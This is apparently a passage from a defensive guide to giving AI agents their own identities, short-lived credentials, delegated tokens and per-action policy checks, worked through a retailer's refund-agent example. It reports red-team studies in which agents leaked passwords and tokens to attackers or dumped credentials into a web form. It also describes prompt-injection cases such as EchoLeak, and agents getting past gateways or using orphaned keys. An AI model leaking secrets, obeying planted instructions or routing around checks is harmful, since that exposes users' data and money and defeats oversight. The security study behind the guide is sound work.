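The agent's four tools may belong to four systems, each with its own list of accounts. System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard that lets a central IAM system create, update and delete accounts in other systems. Companies use it when employees join, change jobs or leave. South describes an experimental extension that would add a record type for agents, listing their owners and group memberships. Microsoft, Okta and others already sell identity products for agents, but these work together only to a limited extent, so a company that uses several may have several records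 for the same agent.

### A credential that expires quickly

The agent now needs a way to prove that it is refund-agent. Many developers use an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. NIST objects that a key doesn't prove identity, because it works for anyone who has it. Keys also tend to give access to a whole service instead of just the part the agent needs, and people leave them in settings files and logs.

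If a key that is valid for 90 days leaks on the first day, a thief can use it for all 90. A token that expires after five minutes gives him five minutes at most. The check in front of the payments service allows 40 refunds an hour. A thief with the token could issue all 40 before it expires, and at $40 each the retailer would lose at most $1,600, even if nobody noticed. With the key, he could issue 40 refunds every hour for 90 days, for a loss of about $3.5 million, though the retailer would almost certainly notice long before then.

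Short-lived tokens make the agent depend on the login server. An agent that works around the clock needs 288 five-minute tokens a day, and refunds stop if the server fails for longer than five minutes. The agent also needs a credential to obtain each new token. If that credential is a permanent password in a settings file, the retailer still has a long-lived secret that can be stolen, as it did with the 90-day key.

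The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids this problem. Software on the retailer's servers, often a companion program called SPIRE, checks details of a running program, such as which machine it is on and which file it started from. If the details match the registration, the software issues the program a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically. The agent exchanges the certificate for access tokens, so nobody has to store a password. This works where one organisation controls the machines. As South notes, another company can't inspect those machines, so it has little reason to trust the result. The certificate also proves only which program is running, so an agent that misreads tickets can still hold a valid one.

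During its five minutes, an ordinary token still works for anyone who copies it. Proof-of-possession tokens, usually built on the Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard, remove that weakness. The harness creates a pair of matching keys and keeps the private one, and the login server ties the token to the public one. With each request, the harness sends a new signature made with the private key, and the payments service refuses the token without it. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce that signature, although an attacker who has taken over the harness's machine can. South mentions FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for financial services, which requires tokens of this general kind. The refund tool is a natural place to use them.

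### Agents that disclosed their secrets

An agent can also leak a credential itself. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested this at Okta, which sells identity products. They ran agents on OpenClaw, the software used in the gym booking, with several language models. They tried to extract secrets by deceiving the agents in conversation and by prompt injection in direct messages and in material the agents read. They also observed how the agents handled passwords and tokens during ordinary work.

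In the most striking result, which involved no attack, Kirk and Daly told an agent to fill in the inquiry form on a website they had built for a fictitious pie business. The agent put all its stored credentials, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, in the email field. It ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to operate without the usual safety restrictions, so we can't infer much from the result about the models that most companies use.

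Agents on better-known models disclosed secrets too. One on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent a Wi-Fi password to an attacker over the messaging service Telegram. It could retrieve the password because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some of the passwords stored on the computer. Another, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, disclosed a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens. That test assumed that the user had given the agent full access to the computer and that the attacker had already taken over the user's Telegram account. In another test, an agent disclosed the refresh token for a Gmail account and then warned that the user should revoke it.

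Other agents refused. One acknowledged that it had live credentials but would not write code that exposed them. Another became so suspicious that it declined to explain how the software stored a token until it was reminded that this information was public.

Kirk and Daly describe individual cases and give no success rates, so such disclosures could happen in one attempt in two or one in a thousand. Okta also has a commercial interest in the conclusion and promotes its product for managing agents on the same page. But the results establish that a model can disclose a secret it has access to, even when it produces a correct warning about the danger a moment later. Their main recommendation, to keep secrets from agents, holds whatever the rate is, because an agent can't reveal a secret it never received.

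The retailer can easily follow that advice. In the kettle refund, the harness attaches the credential after the model has produced its tool call, so the credential never has to appear in the model's input. The retailer must also make sure that none of the agent's tools can read the place where the harness stores it. OpenClaw, for example, can store secrets in an unencrypted settings file that the agent can open, so a credential kept there could still end up in the model's input.

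### Letting a customer delegate to the agent

With its own credential, the agent can prove what it is. The order system still needs to know about the customer. OAuth token exchange, a standard way to trade one token for another with different contents, can provide that:

1. The customer signs in to the shop's website and opens a support chat. The page tells her that an AI agent will look at her orders. The login server issues a token that identifies her.
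2. The harness sends the login server her token together with the agent's own credential, and requests a token for the order system.
3. The login server checks whether the retailer allows refund-agent to act for customers, and with which permissions.
4. It returns a new token that names them both.
5. The harness attaches the new token to the agent's order lookups.

In simplified form, the new token looks like this:

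```
{
  "iss":   "retailer-login",
  "sub":   "customer-4821",
  "act":   { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud":   "order-system",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp":   "14:05"
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, and `sub` identifies the subject, here the customer whose authority the agent is using. The `act` field identifies the actor, which is the agent making the request, and `aud` (audience) identifies the one system that should accept the token. The `scope` field lists the permissions, and `exp` gives the time when the token expires. The login server signs the whole token, so altering any field invalidates the signature.

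The order system can now apply the first rule in the retailer's table and return an order only if the customer on the order matches "sub". When the man from the earlier example signs in and gives the agent his former partner's order number, the order system refuses the request because the token identifies him and the order is hers. The agent is no longer a confused deputy for order lookups, because it no longer acts with more authority than the requester has. Customers who write by email haven't signed in, and anyone can forge a sender's address, so the retailer should send them a link to the login page before the agent looks anything up.

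Refunds are more awkward because the customer has no authority to take money from the retailer, and so can't delegate it to the agent. The agent has to issue refunds on the retailer's authority, using a token that names refund-agent as the subject. South recognises that an agent may alternate between acting for a user and acting independently, and this agent does both within a single ticket. The payments service therefore has to check that the agent itself is permitted to issue refunds, and it separately needs trustworthy information about whose ticket it is.

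Transaction Tokens are one way to carry that information. They preserve the identity of the user and the program, along with the context of the authorisation, as a request passes from one service to the next inside an organisation (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, *Transaction Tokens*, 2026). If the support system, order system and payments service all received the same signed record of the customer and the ticket, the payments service could refuse a refund on somebody else's order. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) proposed additional fields that name the agent and whoever started it.

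All of this assumes that an agent serves one user at a time. An agent in a group chat may take instructions from six employees with different permissions, and South found no widely used protocol for this case. A cautious organisation would give the agent access only to what all six may see, since any of them might read its answer.

### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the refund agent sends photographs of damaged goods to a photo agent that assesses them. The harness exchanges the refund agent's token at the login server for a narrower one, which allows the photo agent to read one photograph for two minutes. Specialists call this narrowing attenuation. Passing on the refund agent's own tokens would be easier, but the photo agent could then read orders and issue refunds.

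South compares two ways to create narrower tokens. With token exchange, a central server issues every narrower token, which adds a little delay but allows policy to be set and access withdrawn in one place. With token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, whoever holds a token can produce a more restricted version without contacting the issuer. That suits large networks of agents, but if the user later withdraws the first agent's access, no clear mechanism extends the withdrawal to restricted tokens already in circulation. For a retailer with 1,000 tickets a day, the delay hardly matters, so token exchange is the better choice.

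A long chain also makes it harder to establish who began it. The token exchange standard allows an "act" field to contain another "act" field, so a token can list the photo agent and, inside that, the refund agent. But under the standard, services should base their decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as background information. South wants the last service in the chain to be able to verify every step back to the user, and considers this hardest where the chain crosses from one company to another.

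South also suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used, because an agent can do a lot in five minutes. If each refund token allowed only one refund, a thief who stole a token could issue only one refund instead of 40.

Narrow permissions don't limit a sub-agent's influence. The photo agent can't send money, but if it reports that an intact kettle is broken, the refund agent will probably pay.

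### Access to another company's systems

The retailer's support workers might use an AI assistant that reads project tickets kept in another company's software. Under ordinary OAuth, each worker approves the connection on a consent screen. The connection then runs directly between the two applications, and the retailer's identity provider, the central service employees use to sign in, has no record of it.

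*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes routing the decision through the identity provider. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed token of the kind shown above.) Priya signs in to the assistant as usual, and the assistant receives a signed statement of who she is. It sends this statement to the identity provider and requests a grant for the ticket software. If the retailer's policy allows the connection, the identity provider signs a grant that names Priya, the assistant and the ticket software's authorisation server. That server checks the grant, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

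Priya never sees a consent screen, since an administrator has made the decision for everyone. The retailer gains a central list of which applications can reach which, and it can close a connection in one place. But Priya may not realise that the assistant can read her tickets, so the retailer should tell her. The grant's required fields identify the user and the client application, but they don't distinguish between agents running inside that application.

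Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced in June that a Model Context Protocol extension for this kind of central control was stable, and listed Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters. Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software, supports the extension in a private beta. An administrator can authorise clients such as Claude, but Atlassian still issues its own limited tokens.

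### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

If the retailer connects the agent to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client on the agent's side sends requests to servers that offer the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, sets out how those servers should check tokens. The rules are optional and apply to connections over the web, while a server that runs on the same computer as the agent takes its credentials from that computer's settings. The retailer therefore can't assume that a tool checks anybody's authority just because its supplier says it "supports MCP".

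Where the rules apply, the client must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A server must not forward the client's token. If the order server needs information from a courier, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token issued by the courier's authorisation server. Otherwise the courier, or anyone who broke into its systems, could use the client's token on the retailer's orders.

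The same document only recommends short-lived tokens and least privilege, and its procedure for obtaining further permissions partly works against least privilege. When a token lacks a permission, the server returns an error listing the permissions needed, and the client can request a new token. That request should include the permissions the client already had, so that it doesn't lose them. This is convenient for a person who uses an application occasionally, but an agent that runs all day might start with permission to read orders and finish with permission to use all four tools. The retailer can prevent this by starting each ticket with a new, minimal token.

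The July revision also discourages an earlier registration method that let any program sign itself up with a server. South had criticised that method because it produced large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person or company. The revision keeps the method for compatibility with older systems but recommends that a client identify itself with a document its maker publishes on the web. This document helps to identify the software product, but in South's view it is not enough to identify an agent, so the retailer also needs its own register.

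### Which standards are final

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes most of these standards. Its drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and details can change until publication.

| Standard | What it does | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues access tokens and defines their use | Final |
| OAuth 2.1 | Combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice | Draft, although MCP relies on it |
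| Token exchange | Trades a token for a narrower or different one | Final |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a key that its holder must have | Final |
| SPIFFE | Gives running programs a verifiable identity | Published specification, outside the IETF |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and deletes accounts across systems | Final; the extension for agents is a draft |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets an identity provider approve access to another company's application | Working-group draft |
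| Transaction Tokens | Carry user, program and context through a chain of services | Working-group draft, close to submission; the extension for agents is one person's draft |
| MCP authorisation | Sets rules for tokens between agents and tools | Current revision published 28 July 2026 |

The drafts are at different stages. Transaction Tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, has the agreement of its working group, which plans to submit it for final review in December. The extension for agents, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), is much less settled because Raut published it as an individual and no working group has adopted it. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant builds on a more general draft about passing identity between organisations. By June, that general draft had passed final review and was awaiting publication, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl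 Status* (2026).

The retailer can meet most of the refund agent's needs with the finished standards: a record, a short-lived credential, a token that names the customer and the agent, and a narrower token for the photo agent. The draft standards matter mostly for long chains of services and for other companies' applications. In those cases, it would be sensible to wait or to buy a product whose maker will keep up with changes to the drafts. NIST's planned practice guide may eventually show how the parts fit together.

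### Removing the identity when the work ends

Suppose the retailer replaces the refund agent. Someone cancels the old agent's credentials, and its requests start to fail, although how soon depends on how often each system checks whether credentials are still valid. South warns against stopping there. The old agent's account may still exist in the order system and the customer database, with all its permissions, and anyone who obtained a new credential for the account could use those permissions.

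The retailer should therefore delete the agent's record centrally and use SCIM to delete its accounts in the connected systems. It should then check that each deletion succeeded and remove the agent's name from any access lists that an administrator edited by hand. It should also assign a new owner to the agent's scheduled jobs and stored photographs, or delete them. It should keep the logs, since a customer may dispute a refund months later. The same procedure should start automatically if the record expires without being renewed.

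Forgotten credentials are more dangerous in a company that runs agents. NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. If a working key from last year's refund agent is still in a shared folder, this year's stock agent could find it while looking for a way to finish a task.

### The right agent and the wrong refund

None of these measures would prevent the 14 mistaken refunds a day, because the customer, the agent and its token would all be genuine. But they would help the retailer investigate the mistakes, since the log would identify the customer, the copy of the agent and the version of the model. If most of the mistakes began on the day the model changed, the retailer could find that out in an afternoon.

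Giving Andrew Bird's agent its own identity, with a token that named Bird as the user, would probably not have changed the outcome of the gym booking either. The gym's software would have identified who was cancelling a stranger's reservation, but it would still have accepted the cancellation. To stop an action like that, a program has to examine the action itself before it takes effect.

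## Checking each action before it runs

A policy check tests one proposed tool call against written rules before the call runs. The program that intercepts the call, usually known as a gateway, sits between the agent and its tools, so an organisation can add or tighten a rule without changing the model.

### From proposal to decision

In the refund for the cracked kettle, the check comes after the model has proposed the payment and before the payments service receives it. The retailer first moves the credential for the payments service from the harness to the gateway, so that the harness can't pay anyone directly. Then:

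1. The model produces a call to the refund tool: order 7731, one kettle, $40.
2. The harness sends the call to the gateway.
3. The gateway checks the agent's own token and reads the signed record of the customer and the ticket.
4. It passes these details to a policy engine, a program that stores the retailer's rules and evaluates them.
5. The policy engine looks up the facts that the rules refer to, such as the price of the kettle, earlier refunds to this customer and the total refunded today.
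6. It returns a decision, which the gateway carries out and logs.

The gateway can forward the call, hold it until a person decides, or refuse it and return an error to the model, which may then propose something else. It can also change the call before forwarding it. The software in *ToolMinimize* (2026), for instance, rewrites tool calls to expose less private data. Changing an amount of money is riskier. If the gateway reduced a $90 refund to $40 without reporting the change, the model's next step would be based on the wrong figure.

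The policy engine should evaluate the rules again when someone approves a held call. If the duty manager accepts a refund after two hours, a support worker may already have refunded the kettle. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes the same problem with a trade that waits in a queue while the trading agent's limit falls. If the policy engine breaks down, the gateway should hold refunds instead of letting them through. An hour's failure would leave a queue of only 12 or 13 refunds.

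The gateway and the policy engine often come from different suppliers. AuthZEN, a standard interface from the OpenID Foundation, gives them a common format for step 4:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "refund-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "7731" },
  "context":  { "customer": "customer-4821",
                "item": "kettle", "amount": 40 }
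}
```

In AuthZEN, the policy engine replies `true` to allow a call or `false` to refuse it, and it can add extra information. To hold a call, the engine and the program that queries it need a shared convention, for example that the engine replies `false` and adds "needs approval". AuthZEN makes it easier to replace a policy engine, but the retailer still has to write the rules.

The policy engine never receives the customer's message, but it can still make a bad decision if a fact it needs is missing or wrong.

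### Why the payments service keeps its own permissions

Even if every refund passes through a gateway, giving the gateway one powerful credential and dropping the checks behind it would recreate the shared service account there. Any fault in the gateway's rules, or any break-in, would then expose every order.

A restriction can also disappear between two systems that both work correctly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy correctly records the content and the recipient. But the credential that the system issues from this policy grants only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would accept any message to any person. Their requirement is that

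effects the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023, helps to meet it. An ordinary scope is a short label such as "refunds:write". With the extension, a program can request a token whose permissions have several fields:

```
{
  "type":       "retailer-refund",
  "actions":    ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-7731",
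  "max_amount": 40
}
```

The payments service can now refuse a refund on any other order, or one for $41, even if the gateway has let it through. The standard supplies the format, but the retailer has to define what a "retailer-refund" is and program the payments service to enforce it. A token can't keep track of a daily total, because the total changes with every refund.

The gateway and the service that receives the call must also interpret it in the same way. Some payment services treat a refund request with no amount as a request to refund the whole payment. A rule that refuses amounts above $200 might let such a request through, and the service would then refund the whole payment, even if it was $600. The gateway should therefore refuse any call with a missing field.

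An agent that can run code or use a web browser may bypass the gateway by reaching the payments service without a refund tool call, especially if it finds an old key in a shared folder. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that work at a lower level to cover such routes: ceLLMate intercepts the requests a browser sends, and AgentBound confines the programs that provide an agent's tools. The retailer's case is simpler because it can configure the payments service to accept the agent's refunds only from the gateway's machine, and leave the agent without a browser.

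### Four ways to write the rules

A policy engine can use rules based on roles or attributes, the two usual ways to control access. Two other approaches are useful for agents. The first bases access on recorded relationships between people, programs and things. The engine stores facts such as "this customer placed order 7731" and "this ticket concerns order 7731", and allows an action if a chain of these links connects the agent to the order. Google's Zanzibar system works this way, as does OpenFGA, an open-source program modelled on it. In the second approach, a language model generates a small policy for each task.

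| Way of writing | A rule for refunds | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| By role | An account with the role "refund agent" may issue refunds | Too broad, because it covers every order and every amount |
| By attribute | Allow if the order has arrived and the amount is at most $200 | A missing or wrong field produces a wrong decision |
| By relationship | Allow if the agent is handling a ticket about this order from the customer who placed it | A ticket that nobody closes leaves the access in place |
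| Generated for the task | On this ticket, allow one refund of at most $40 for the kettle | The model that writes the policy misreads the ticket |

The retailer can combine all three. A role can determine whether the agent may use the refund tool, relationships can determine which orders it can refund, and attributes can determine how much.

### Adding agents to policies that already exist

A large company may have thousands of access rules for its employees and little appetite for writing them again for agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose adding a layer to the existing rules. They keep everything the rules say about people and add three kinds of record: agents, sessions (an agent at work on something) and scopes (the part of the organisation where a session is valid). Then, for each permission,

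who has access = people with access already ∪ (agents active in the right scope ∩ agents to which a person with access has delegated)

In their example, Alice can read a project's design documents and commit code to its repository. She delegates these permissions to a planning agent for a limited time. The planning agent passes permission to read documents to one sub-agent and permission to commit code to another. If a document contains an instruction to push the whole repository to production and the sub-agent reading it tries to comply, the check fails because that sub-agent only has permission to read documents. When Alice's delegation expires, both sub-agents lose their access at once.

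Ibrahim and Li prove that the added layer doesn't change people's access, and that an agent gets access only through a chain of delegation from someone who has it. Their proof doesn't require that person to be the one making the request, which matters when an agent serves many people. Suppose a man asks about his former partner's order while she has her own chat open with the same agent. She has access to the order and has delegated to refund-agent, so the basic check would succeed although he is the one asking. The retailer can avoid this by registering each conversation as a separate agent and deleting its delegation when the ticket closes.

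The published tests measure speed. Ibrahim and Li built artificial data sets that resemble Google Drive and Slack, the largest with about 786,000 recorded links, and ran 1,000 operations on each. In the largest, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the added layer and 5.3 without it. The mean more than doubled, which suggests that a minority of checks were much slower. The delay is still tiny compared with the seconds a language model takes to answer. It is not yet known how well the layer withstands real attacks on real company data.

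### The refund agent's rules

The retailer's rules for refunds fit on half a page:

```
WHEN refund-agent proposes refund(order, item, amount):

  REFUSE if any field is missing
  REFUSE if order is not the order on the ticket
  REFUSE if this customer did not place the order
  REFUSE if amount is more than the price paid for item
  REFUSE if anyone has already refunded item

  HOLD for the duty manager if
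      customer's refunds in last 30 days + amount > $200
  HOLD for the support manager if
      unapproved refunds this hour = 40
      or unapproved refunds today + amount > $15,000

  OTHERWISE add amount to today's total and ALLOW

REFUSE any call that no rule mentions
```

The first line about the ticket depends on who recorded the order there. If the agent fills in that field from the customer's message, it can make any order "the order on the ticket", and the rule no longer restricts it. So the customer selects the order from her own list on the website when she opens the chat, and the agent can't edit her choice. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that information may help to carry out a decision without authorising it. For example, the agent can take the kettle's price from the order system, but it can't treat a customer's message saying that a manager has approved $500 as the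 approval. That has to come from the duty manager's own account.

Before these rules, the agent used a shared account with access to all 500,000 orders. If 50,000 of them are still eligible for a refund and average $80, a faulty agent making one refund every five seconds could refund up to $4,000,000 in just under three days. With the rules, it can pay out at most $15,000 a day without a person's approval, compared with $11,400 in normal use.

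This is a large improvement, although it compares a total with a daily rate. If nobody reacted for a month, the agent could still pay out $450,000. That is unlikely, because a run of false $200 refunds would reach the daily limit within two hours, and the support manager would start to receive held refunds that day. A slower loss could go unnoticed if it stayed within the $3,600 between normal daily use and the limit. Eighteen dishonest customers a day, each claiming $200 for goods that arrived intact, would never trigger the limit, and over a year they could take $1.3 million.

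A lower limit would catch more of that but would also hold more legitimate refunds. On a day after a holiday, when refunds are 40 percent above normal, the agent would issue $15,960 in small refunds without a limit. The current limit would hold about 24 of them, a tolerable amount of work for the support manager, while a limit of $12,000 would hold about 99. The retailer should therefore base the limit on a year of daily totals, and hold refunds above it instead of refusing them.

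### One limit shared by many copies

On a busy evening, the retailer runs 20 copies of the agent. Suppose they have refunded $14,960 and each copy then proposes a $40 refund at the same moment. If the policy engine reads the total 20 times before updating it, every refund passes and the day ends at $15,760. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the total and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. The first refund then reserves the last $40, and the gateway holds the other 19.

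Timeouts cause a related problem. If the connection drops after the gateway forwards a refund, nobody can tell whether the payments service has paid it. If the agent tries again, the customer may be refunded twice. Software engineers usually prevent this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so that the service recognises the repeat. The amount should stay reserved until the service confirms whether it paid.

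Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not repeat a request exactly after a timeout. It can change the amount, split the request in two or use another tool, and the identifier then no longer matches. Suppose the retailer adds a fifth tool that sends replacements. The refund for the kettle times out, the agent sends a new kettle instead, and then the refund goes through. The customer ends up with both a new kettle and a refund, even though every call was permitted.

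The remedy is to apply the limit to each item sold, in this case the kettle. The policy engine keeps one record per item, a refund or replacement marks that record as settled, and both tools must check it. This prevents one harmful sequence that someone had foreseen. Some researchers write broader rules that cover the whole history of an agent's calls, including their order and the source of each value. Someone must still foresee the harmful combination to write such a rule, and the rules cover only calls that pass through the monitor.

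### How well rules written in advance work

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) created and tested AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule specifies an event, conditions and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a different action or have the model reconsider. One example rule holds a bank transfer for the user's confirmation if the recipient isn't a family member.

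The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the unflagged programs, 58 were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the flaw being tested. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91 percent of the remaining programs. On review, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false. Because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, the result is good evidence that rules stop the risks they were written for, but weaker evidence that they stop others.

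In a second test, an agent planned household tasks for a robot. Without rules, it completed 79 percent of the tasks in which something might break or fall, and smaller shares in most other hazardous categories. With rules, it completed no hazardous tasks. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, a loss of about 7 percent of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. If the retailer's rules were equally strict, about 22 proper refunds a day would fail. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

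Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules from a few examples. These rules flagged 87 percent of the risky code in cases the model hadn't seen. Some were too narrow, such as a rule to protect configuration files that recognised only the files named in the examples. Others were too strict, such as a rule to prevent harm from spilled liquids that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. A person reviewing the rules can quickly spot one that is too strict, but is much more likely to overlook a file missing from a list.

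### Policies generated for each task

A fixed rule has to suit every ticket, but the $200 limit is generous for a $40 kettle and too low for a $230 coffee machine. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes a system called Conseca that writes a new policy for each request. A language model writes the policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. An ordinary program then checks each proposed action against the policy. The model that writes the policy doesn't see the untrusted emails and web pages that the agent may read.

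*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this design for assuming that the model that writes the policy is reliable. It also argues that an agent under an attacker's influence could predict what the policy will allow, and reach a harmful result through a series of actions that each look innocent.

A policy written at the start can also be too narrow, because an agent often learns what a task requires only halfway through. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the policy change during the task but treats additions and restrictions differently. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model that maintains the policy proposes adding those tools. This expansion needs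 approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the Slack tool to that one recipient, and the restriction takes effect automatically. One of the emails then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and proposes adding the tool for sending email, that would be another expansion and would need approval.

A language model doesn't decide which changes count as expansions. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

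A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, tests this exactly. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent with it. On ASB, a set of ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The paper doesn't report the delay, which could be noticeable because a language model runs once or twice more after each tool call.

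In these main tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The mathematical guarantee depends on somebody refusing bad expansions, so it explains little of the low rates. They mostly show that a language model can write sensible policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6 percent of the updates needed a decision. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded only 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it, so a company with a newer model would probably gain less.

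Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that attacks come from material the agent reads, but the refund agent's user is the customer, who may be the fraudster. A policy generated from his message could allow the refund he wants. Progent partly addresses this with fixed rules that take precedence, so no generated policy can allow a call that a fixed rule forbids. The retailer should keep its half page of rules as the fixed part and use generated policies only to restrict the agent further, for instance to one refund of $40 on the kettle ticket.

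It should also change Progent's standard reply to a refused call, which tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. That reply helps an agent that has mistyped a name, but after a refused refund it could lead the agent to look for a smaller amount or another tool that gets past the rules.

MiniScope, another system, looks for the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan. It uses the fact that some OAuth scopes include others. For example, permission to manage a calendar includes permission to read it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that MiniScope settles the remaining choices by giving permissions weights and minimising the total, with no discussion of whether there is only one best answer. Often there isn't an obvious one. Reading everything about one customer and reading the delivery status of every order are both limited permissions,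 but neither includes the other, so the choice between them depends on who sets the weights.

Zhou and Zhang object that a plan may itself require more access than the task does. An agent could plan to assess the kettle by reading the customer's entire purchase history, and every permission would be necessary for that plan, even though a plan that uses only the photograph and one order needs much less access. They propose that the agent first look for a plan that fits within its existing permissions, and request more only if it finds none. But an agent may need to explore before it can tell which plans would work, and they consider how much access to allow for this one of the unsolved problems.

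### Whether permissions can express what somebody wants

The gateway still allows the 14 mistaken refunds a day, so these checks are arguably testing the wrong thing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani et al., 2026) calls this the gap between intent and permission. It describes PAuth, an attempt to close the gap by deriving narrow permissions from parts of the user's request. But a request can be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

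Shi and colleagues accept the same limitation. They exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so they removed two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. The agent was allowed to book a hotel, and nothing in the call shows that it chose the wrong one.

A policy check is still useful, even though the objection is right about what it can recognise. The retailer can stop an agent at $15,000 without working out why it has started to refund thousands of orders. This kind of limit works equally well whether the cause is a misreading, a fraud or a software fault.

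A rule can also check some intentions if the website records them. The mistaken refunds go to customers who only asked about the returns policy. The website could show a button, "Request a refund for this item", and the policy engine could refuse any refund unless the customer had pressed it. Most people who only had a question wouldn't press it, though a few would by mistake. The button would add a step for the 300 customers a day who do want their money back. A dishonest customer would press it too, and the agent would still have to rely on his message and photograph, which he controls.

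## Containing an agent that reads untrusted text

A customer can also use a message to give the agent instructions. Suppose the retailer adds a tool that searches old support tickets, so the agent can see how support workers handled similar faults. Each search returns ten tickets, with the names and addresses of the people who wrote them. A customer with a genuine account then reports a cracked kettle and tells the agent to include the details of all similar complaints in its reply. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, which is prompt injection, it proposes an email containing ten strangers' addresses.

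Access management would allow this email. The man has signed in, the agent's token is valid, and the agent is allowed to search tickets and send email. The email goes to the address on the account, as the retailer's rules require, because the account is his. He has no right to read other people's tickets, but the search runs on the agent's own authority, so the agent is a confused deputy again. The token identifies the agent making the request, but not who wrote the text that led to it.

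*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes a known attack of this type called EchoLeak. A malicious document in a company email led an AI agent to send sensitive data to the attacker's server without any user action.

### Filters on what the agent reads and writes

An input filter examines text before it reaches the model. Some filters check the source, for example by accepting web pages only from approved sites. The retailer can't do that with customers, since anyone may open an account, so it needs a filter that checks the content. Such a filter can use fixed patterns or a second language model to look for planted instructions.

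Suppose the filter catches 95 percent of planted instructions and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate messages. If two of the day's 1,000 messages contain planted instructions, the filter will flag about 12 messages, about ten of them legitimate. Refusing every flagged message would mostly turn away customers who need help. It's better to pass those messages to a support worker, who could review them in about an hour a day at five minutes each.

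An output filter checks what the model produces. The gateway's rules on amounts already do this for refunds, and the retailer could add a program that holds any email containing a postal address or order number from outside the customer's own account. It would probably catch the ten addresses, but it could miss what a named person had complained about, because such private facts have no fixed format.

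Filters that do well on a fixed set of test attacks do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Kim and colleagues report that such attackers often get past model-based detectors.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The alternative is to build the agent so that planted text can't choose its actions, even if a model is taken in by it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two language models, one that chooses actions and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, develops this idea. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

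- The planner is a language model that receives only the trusted request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, containing the tool calls the task may need.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return an answer, such as a name or a date.
- The interpreter is an ordinary program that runs the plan. It makes the tool calls itself and stores the results as variables, whose contents the planner never sees. It also attaches tags to each value.
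- The policies are short functions that examine each proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and allow or refuse the call.

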